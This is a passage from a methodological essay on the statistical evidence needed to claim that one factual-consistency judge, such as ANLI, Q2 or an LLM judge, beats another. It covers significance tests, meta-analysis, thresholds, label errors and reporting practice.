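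Part of Demšar's argument is against averaging results across data sets. In each year from 1999 to 2003, at most 10% of the relevant papers at a major machine learning conference reported such averages. In an average, an excellent result on one data set can hide poor results on the others. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same on every data set, which Demšar accepts only for related problems, such as text-mining tasks with similar properties. The paired t-test has both weaknesses, and with fewer than about 30 data sets it also requires normally distributed differences, which are hard to check for in a small sample.

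Demšar recommends Wilcoxon's signed-rank test instead. We rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then add up the ranks separately for each judge's wins. As an example, Demšar compares the AUCs of two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The rank sums are 93 and 12. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, as it is here.

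For ANLI and Q2, the ranks are:

| Corpus | ANLI minus Q2, points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNNDM | −1.4 | 1 |
| FRANK | 1.6 | 2 |
| SummEval | 1.7 | 3 |
| BEGIN | 2.9 | 4 |
| PAWS | −3.3 | 5 |
| Q2 corpus | −8.2 | 6 |
| DialFact | −8.4 | 7 |
| MNBM | 9.2 | 8 |
| QAGS-XSum | 12.9 | 9 |

In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the ranks of the differences favoring ANLI add up to 26 and those favoring Q2 to 19. With nine corpora, the smaller sum would have to be 5 or less for significance at the 5% level, and p is 0.73. The sign test, which counts only wins, would require eight wins out of nine at the same level, and ANLI has five. Against FactCC, ANLI wins on all nine corpora, and both tests give p = 0.004.

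Wilcoxon's test protects well against one extreme corpus, but it doesn't estimate how large the lead is or how much it varies. It also ignores precision, so a lead on 239 texts counts as much as one on 8,689. With five corpora it can't reach the 5% level, because even five wins out of five give p = 0.06.

### Counting the corpora with a real difference

Some papers count a judge's win on a corpus only if it is statistically significant there. Demšar objects that this discards evidence. If judge A beat judge B on each of 1,000 corpora, but never significantly, the count would be zero, even though chance couldn't plausibly explain 1,000 wins in a row.

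The counting method of Dror and colleagues avoids this problem by combining weak p-values. By this method, Mate was better on at least five of seven genres. The method also limits the chance of overcounting. In simulations of 100 independent data sets with no real differences, it overcounted 2% of the time with Fisher's method, while simply counting significant wins overcounted 96% of the time.

Dror and colleagues also compared two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 23 languages. Using Fisher's method, they report a count of 16 languages on which the programs differ, but the p-values don't show which program is better. Holm's procedure identifies six specific languages, and each program is better on three of them. The count of 16 is therefore evidence that the programs differ on many languages, not that one of them is generally better.

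To count wins for a particular judge, we need one-sided p-values. Using the approximate standard errors, we find that ANLI is better than Q2 on at least two corpora (MNBM and QAGS-XSum) and Q2 is better on at least three (DialFact, PAWS and the Q2 corpus). These counts are more informative than an average lead of 0.8 points, but they apply only to the nine corpora and don't estimate how often either judge would win on new ones.

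### Random-effects meta-analysis

Meta-analysis uses both the size of each difference and its precision. The simplest version assumes that the true difference is the same on every corpus and weights each result by 1/σi². For ANLI and Q2, this gives 80% of the weight to DialFact and PAWS, which have the smallest standard errors. Q2 then leads by 4.1 points, with a narrow interval from 3.6 to 4.7. But the true difference is not the same on every corpus, as the reversals in the previous section show.

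Random-effects meta-analysis allows the true difference to vary between corpora and uses weights of 1/(σi² + τ²). When τ² is large, the weights are nearly equal, because even a very precise result describes only one corpus. Each of the nine corpora now gets between 9% and 12% of the weight, and ANLI leads by 0.4 points.

The conventional 95% interval for this average runs from −3.2 to 3.9 points, narrower than the t interval above (−4.7 to 6.3). This is partly because the usual estimate of τ² gives DialFact and PAWS more influence and is 26 instead of 48. The conventional method also multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and treats τ² as known. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study of such intervals, notes that this method can make results look more precise than they are. With nine corpora, the wider t interval is safer.

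A Bayesian version can include the uncertainty in τ². *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) fits one model to the results on all data sets. The model estimates the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent, and uses the results on the other data sets to improve the estimate for each one. It also keeps information discarded by Wilcoxon's test, which Demšar, a co-author, had recommended ten years earlier. *Time for a change* (2016) points out that reducing each data set to one average difference ignores the uncertainty in that difference, which can vary a lot between data sets. *Is the Best Better?* (2020) applies this kind of model to language processing and uses it to predict the difference on an unseen data set.

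With few corpora, Bayesian predictions depend on the prior, which is what we assume about τ² before seeing the data. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies of task switching, in which people with eating disorders did worse than healthy people by 0.36 standard deviations on average. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.12 to 0.84 with one vague prior and from −0.01 to 0.73 with another. With only nine corpora, the prior could matter even more.

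### Corpora that nobody sampled

All the intervals for new corpora treat the existing ones as a random sample, but *TRUE* selected corpora that already had suitable labels. Some also share sources. For example, all five summarization corpora come from two news collections. The nine corpora are therefore not fully independent, and even the wide intervals above may be too narrow.

Texts within a benchmark are often not a random sample either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 27% of them used convenience sampling, such as reusing questions from an existing exam. Only 17% used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their items.

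Statisticians know that the sampling assumption is a fiction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the population from which a benchmark's questions come hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody samples medical studies at random, since researchers design each one in response to earlier results. They instead justify the model by exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another.

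For ANLI and Q2, this justification is weak if we know the new task. We expect ANLI to do better on summarization than on dialogue corpora, so the nine leads aren't exchangeable. We could use only the five summarization corpora, where ANLI leads by 4.8 points on average. But with so few corpora, the interval for that average runs from −2.6 to 12.2, and the prediction interval for a new summarization corpus runs from −15 to 25.

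Exchangeability also can't extend a result to kinds of text that the benchmark doesn't include. We can't learn from the nine corpora how the judges would compare on legal contracts or medical records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a benchmark score supports conclusions about the population that the test data represent, and that broader conclusions need further assumptions. An interval computed from *TRUE* therefore can't justify the claim that one judge is better on all tasks.

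The intervals are still useful for rejecting claims that a result carries over to new tasks. Even if we generously assume that the benchmark's corpora were sampled at random, the data don't show that ANLI is better than Q2 on average over similar corpora. ANLI's lead over FactCC does hold under that assumption, but extending it to contracts would still require an argument that contracts resemble the tested texts.

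For a single new task, labelling some of its texts is usually more informative than any of these predictions. Labelling 235 independent texts, as many as QAGS-CNNDM has, would give the difference between ANLI and Q2 to within about 5 points, compared with 17 for the prediction from the other corpora.

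## What to show before claiming that one judge beats another

The claim that one judge beats another can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others. The table lists five versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest, with the result for ANLI over Q2.

| Claim | Evidence needed | ANLI over Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AUC on one corpus | A paired interval that excludes zero, on a corpus chosen in advance | Holds on MNBM and QAGS-XSum, but Q2 leads on DialFact |
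| Higher average AUC on named corpora | An interval for the average difference, with the weights stated | Not shown with equal weights (−0.4 to 2.0 points) |
| Better on some corpora, and not worse on any by more than a set margin | Corrected tests for the wins, and a limit on the possible loss on every corpus | Fails, since ANLI trails by 8.4 points on DialFact |
| Better on new corpora of the same kind | An interval that treats the corpora as a sample, and a reason to expect new ones to resemble them | Not shown (−4.7 to 6.3 points) |
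| Better for a given use | The errors that matter in that use, measured on texts like the user's own | Depends on the use |

To claim that a judge loses to another by no more than a set margin on any corpus, researchers first choose the largest loss that users would accept, say 2 points. For each corpus, they then subtract 1.645 standard errors from the difference in AUC to get a one-sided 95% lower limit. This limit must be above −2 on every corpus. The requirement needs no correction for multiple tests, because a judge that is truly more than 2 points worse on some corpus has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing on all of them. Claims that the judge wins on particular corpora do need a correction, because researchers can pick those corpora after seeing the results.

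ANLI meets this standard against FactCC. With the same approximate standard errors as before, the lowest of its eleven limits is 0.8 points, on QAGS-CNNDM.

Small corpora make it hard to rule out a 2-point loss in AUC on every corpus. If two judges are equally good, a corpus like QAGS-CNNDM would need about 2,600 texts instead of 235 to give an 80% chance of ruling out that loss. Even with an 80% chance on each of nine independent corpora, the chance of ruling it out on all nine would be only 13%.

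A judge can be better for a particular use without being better on average, so the last claim in the table doesn't depend on the others. Supporting it requires measurements that AUC doesn't provide.

### Thresholds and the cost of errors

AUC covers every threshold, but a filter uses only one, and missed errors and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. In the C2-Faith test of mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught slightly more wrong steps than o4-mini but rejected far more correct ones. If one step in ten is wrong, DeepSeek catches about 2.7 more errors per 1,000 steps and raises 173 more false alarms. It is the better filter only if a missed error does at least 65 times as much harm as a false alarm.

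A developer also has to find a good threshold, often using texts from another source. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested how well this works for eleven judges on the nine corpora in *TRUE*'s average. For each corpus, Opitz used the other eight to fit a curve that converts a judge's score into the probability that a text is consistent. The judge then accepted every text with a probability above 0.5.

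| Judge | Average AUC | Average accuracy | AUC on MNBM | Accuracy on MNBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Q2 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 86.7 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 88.2 |
| BLEU | 66.5 | 56.6 | 49.3 | 89.8 |

ANLI has the highest average AUC of the eleven judges, but Q2 has the highest average accuracy. Opitz concludes that AUC can mislead people about which judge will work best in practice.

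I don't think the change at the top is good evidence for this, because it depends on MNBM. Only 10.2% of the summaries in MNBM are consistent, so a program that rejects everything is 89.8% accurate. BLEU gets exactly this accuracy, although its AUC is no better than guessing. Without MNBM, ANLI leads again, 74.1 to 73.6. Opitz also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, and ANLI and Q2 tie on it at 40.7 out of 100.

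The results are much stronger evidence that a borrowed threshold can fail badly. FactCC's AUC on SummEval is 75.9, so it ranks those summaries fairly well, but its accuracy with a threshold from the other corpora is 18.4%. This is exactly the share of inconsistent summaries in SummEval, which suggests that the threshold made FactCC reject practically every summary.

Fitting the threshold on the same corpus helps. When Opitz used 80% of each corpus for fitting and the rest for testing, Q2 reached 79.3% and ANLI 75.7%. With isotonic regression, a more flexible way to fit the curve, both reached 78.4%, so Q2's lead depended on the fitting method. ANLI's scores may be harder to fit because nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. Their variance is 0.24, and the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.25.

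Someone who claims that one judge is the better filter should choose both judges' thresholds by the same method, on texts not used in the evaluation, and report each judge's true positive and true negative rates. A judge that rejects everything can have high accuracy in a corpus where most texts are bad, but one of these two rates will be zero.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Landesberg's test with GPT-5, which scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, shows how an overall measure can exaggerate a judge's value for this. Over all 20,000 answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To measure how much the choices improved, Landesberg used

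recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

with each quality averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with an interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, not much more than the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

Much of the correlation of 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. A developer has to pick one at random, and its quality will be 0.74 on average.

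In SummEval, only about 1% of all pairs of summaries come from the same article, so AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between summaries of different articles, which nobody makes when choosing a summary. If the judge will choose between summaries of one article, we should compute AUC only from pairs that share an article.

But does this change which judge is better? Landesberg compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

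| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation made each judge look more useful than it was, but here it ranked the judges in the same order as recovery. The within-prompt correlation put one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, in the wrong order, though that could be noise.

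Comparing correlations from different tests can mislead. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the first test, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at close choices. In a pilot with several answers from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%, though the pilot had just 24 prompts.

A judge's performance also depends on how the developer asks for the judgment. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's recovery was 21.1% when it scored each answer separately and 61.2% when it compared the two directly, mainly because direct comparison produced far fewer ties. About 500 of those pairs were very easy, which inflates both figures. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, comparing every pair worked less well than scoring. Evidence for a claim about choosing answers should therefore come from the same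 procedure and number of answers that the developer will use.

### Comparing two systems

Judges are also commonly used to compare two systems by the average scores of their outputs. A judge can rank texts well and still be biased against one of the systems, for example because it prefers long answers. Arawjo simulated biased judges and ran ordinary significance tests on their raw scores. On 1-to-5 ratings, for most measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement between judges and people was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

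Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses some human labels to correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs from each system, and people score a random 100 of them. For each system, we take the judge's average over the 1,000 outputs and add the average of (human score − judge score) over the 100. If the judge is too generous to one system, this correction is negative and cancels the error. The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty in the correction. Anyone claiming that one judge is better for comparing systems should show how much each judge's average error differs between the systems, which AUC doesn't measure.

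### Errors in the human labels

Sometimes a judge disagrees with a label because the label is wrong. *TRUE* examined 80 texts on which ANLI, Q2 and SummaC all disagreed with the label, and found that 35 of the labels were wrong. Among 100 texts on which one or two of the three disagreed with the label, 27 labels were wrong, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

Random labelling errors could explain the much higher rate of wrong labels among the hard texts, even if annotators didn't struggle with the same texts as the judges. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, and the three judges are all correct on 65% of texts and all mistaken on 8%. All three would then appear to fail on 65% of the mislabelled texts, because their correct answers disagree with the labels, but on only 8% of the correctly labelled texts. Wrong labels would make up 47% of their shared failures, close to the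 44% that the team found.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked the labels of 160 texts from each of four *TRUE* corpora. They had four LLMs label the texts with several prompts and combined the answers. Two of the researchers then reviewed every text on which the LLMs disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They found wrong original labels on 21.2% of the texts from BEGIN, 16.9% from MNBM, 8.1% from VitaminC and 6.2% from PAWS.

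These figures are probably too low, since nobody reviewed the texts on which the LLMs agreed with the original label. Reviewing only the disagreements also favors the LLMs. Every correction is on a text where the combined LLMs had disagreed with the old label, so the new labels can only raise their score. Nahum and colleagues report that LLMs do up to 15% better with the new labels, but part of that improvement comes from this choice of texts.

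If label errors are random, we can calculate what they do to an AUC. Let α be the share of texts labelled good that are really bad, and β the share labelled bad that are really good. A pair with one text of each label is a real good-bad pair with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the judge orders it correctly with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability αβ, both labels are wrong and the pair is the wrong way round. Otherwise the two texts are really of the same kind, and the judge gets the pair "right" half the time. Adding these up gives

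measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − ½)

which is equivalent to a formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019). Both judges' AUCs shrink towards ½ by the same factor, so the gap between them shrinks too, but the order doesn't change. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing, in 2015, that training for the best AUC on such labels leads to the same model as training on clean ones.

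Labeling errors can shrink the measured AUC gap between two judges a lot when one label is rare. In a corpus like MNBM with 2,500 summaries, of which only 150 are really consistent, annotators who mislabel 5% at random would label about 118 inconsistent summaries "consistent". Those errors would make up 45% of all the summaries with that label, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as only about 5.5.

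Errors in real labels may not be random. If annotators overlook small mistakes in names and dates, a judge that catches them scores worse on those texts than one that misses them, and the ranking of the two can reverse. On Polytope, the order of SummaC and QuestEval changed after researchers relabelled the summaries. A good check is to take the texts on which the two judges disagree most, whichever judge the original label favours, and have people relabel them without seeing the scores. Relabelling a random sample of the other texts as well shows how common errors are overall.

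### Extra problems with LLM judges

An LLM judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks words) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Researchers should run the judge several times and report how much its AUC varies. If users will run it only once per text, the reported AUC should be for single runs, because averaging each text's scores over five runs would usually make the judge look more accurate than it will be in use. The bootstrap can include the variation between runs by picking one of a text's stored scores at random each time it draws that text.

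Prompts are also a problem, because writing one is a form of training. Arawjo points out that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the labelled texts used to adjust a judge from those used to check it. A comparison with ANLI on SummEval would be especially unfair if researchers had rewritten the LLM judge's prompt until it worked well there, since nobody adjusted ANLI to that corpus. Researchers should finalize the prompt before running it on the test texts and report how many versions they tried.

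Any current LLM judge may also have seen the test texts and their labels in training, because all eleven *TRUE* corpora have been public for years. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing for overlap between training and test data and keeping some items private. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models did significantly better than on newly written problems of the same kind. We can likewise check whether an LLM judge's lead over an older judge holds on newly labelled texts. Overfitting can happen even without overlap, because researchers who work on the same benchmark for years tend to keep the methods that happen to suit it.

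Finally, companies update their models, so the same product name can refer to different models in different months. Landesberg names the exact version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the settings. Once a company withdraws a version, nobody can run that judge again, and others can check the result only from its saved scores. Users also need a small labelled set of their own to retest the judge after each update.

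### What to report

A paper that compares two judges should cover the following:

- The choices made before seeing any test results: corpora, main measure, weights, thresholds, prompts and any margin.
- A table with both AUCs on every corpus, the number of good and bad texts, and a paired interval for each difference.
- What the bootstrap redraws, whether texts, articles, systems or whole corpora.
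- The weights behind any average, and the result under at least one other sensible set of weights.
- The number of comparisons, including abandoned prompts and judges, and the correction for them.
- Any corpora or task families on which the order reverses, with a test of the reversal.
- For an LLM judge, the dated version, full prompt, settings, number of runs and any known overlap with its training data.
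- Every judge's score for every text, with the labels and an identifier for the source.

The scores are especially useful because they let other researchers compute what the paper left out. For ANLI and Q2, researchers could replace the assumed correlation of 0.5 with the real one. Without the scores, later papers can only copy averages, which don't allow a paired test. Such copying is common in machine translation, where *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) found that nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work.

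Here is how a paper could report the comparison between ANLI and Q2, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets:

> On nine corpora with equal weights, ANLI had a mean AUC of 81.5 and Q2 had 80.7, a difference of 0.8 points (−0.4 to 2.0, for these nine corpora only). The order of the two judges reversed between corpora (Gail–Simon test, p < 0.001). After a Holm correction for nine tests, ANLI was significantly better on MNBM, by 9.2 points (5.6 to 12.8), and on QAGS-XSum, by 12.9 (6.9 to 18.9). Q2 was significantly better on DialFact, by 8.4 points (7.4 to 9.4), on the Q2 corpus, by 8.2 (5.4 to 11.0), and on PAWS, by 3.3 (2.5 to 4.1). The other four differences were not significant. With equal weights for summarization, dialogue and paraphrasing, Q2 led by 1.0 point (0.2 to 1.9). On a new corpus of a similar kind, the difference could be anywhere from 17 points in favour of Q2 to 18 in favour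 of ANLI, so we don't claim that either judge is better in general.

These intervals treat all texts as independent, so redrawing whole articles would probably widen some of them.

The abstract needs the same care. When a lead is small or inconsistent, Oh suggests using a phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art" and including the win rate and effect size. It would be accurate to write that ANLI had a slightly higher average AUC than Q2 but beat it on only five of nine corpora.

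### How often papers report any of this

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes this figure as the share of papers that report any statistics. That description is too broad, although *Measuring what Matters* itself later calls the figure the share with any statistical testing.

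The 445 papers all introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, so the figure doesn't show how often papers that propose a new judge test their claims. The figure is also only approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement over all the questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Marie and colleagues checked 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the share with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar (2021), in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*, put the share at less than 30% in recent years, based on the same survey. Researchers also proposed at least 108 new automatic metrics in that decade and claimed they were better than BLEU. At the conferences surveyed, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation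 paper other than the one that introduced them.

Strong claims remain common. Oh counted papers at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share with "state-of-the-art" in the abstract was often above 30%. Oh blames incentives more than ignorance, since cautious authors are at a disadvantage when reviewers expect a winner. Oh wants conferences to ask whether a claim's wording matches the evidence.

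### Two objections

For claims about existing corpora, most of this evidence costs almost nothing to produce, because it uses scores that the researchers already have. Marie and colleagues call significance testing one of the most cost-effective ways to check a difference. Repeated runs of an LLM judge do cost money, but five runs over all 1,600 SummEval summaries would cost about $100 at the price that Si and colleagues gave for GPT-5.2.

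New human labels are the main expense, but they are needed mostly for claims about new corpora or a particular use. A team that can't afford them can still publish the comparison and limit its claim to the corpora it tested. Oh similarly argues that engineers who only want the model with the best average can reasonably use the average to find a good model, but not to claim broad superiority.

The other objection, that every difference becomes significant with a large enough corpus, is true, but a confidence interval and an equivalence margin already show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

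A significance test is needed even when the difference is large, because a large difference can be an accident. Marie and colleagues took the output of a Japanese-to-English translation system and replaced a single sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. The system's BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop most readers would consider enormous, but a paired bootstrap showed no significant difference between the two versions.
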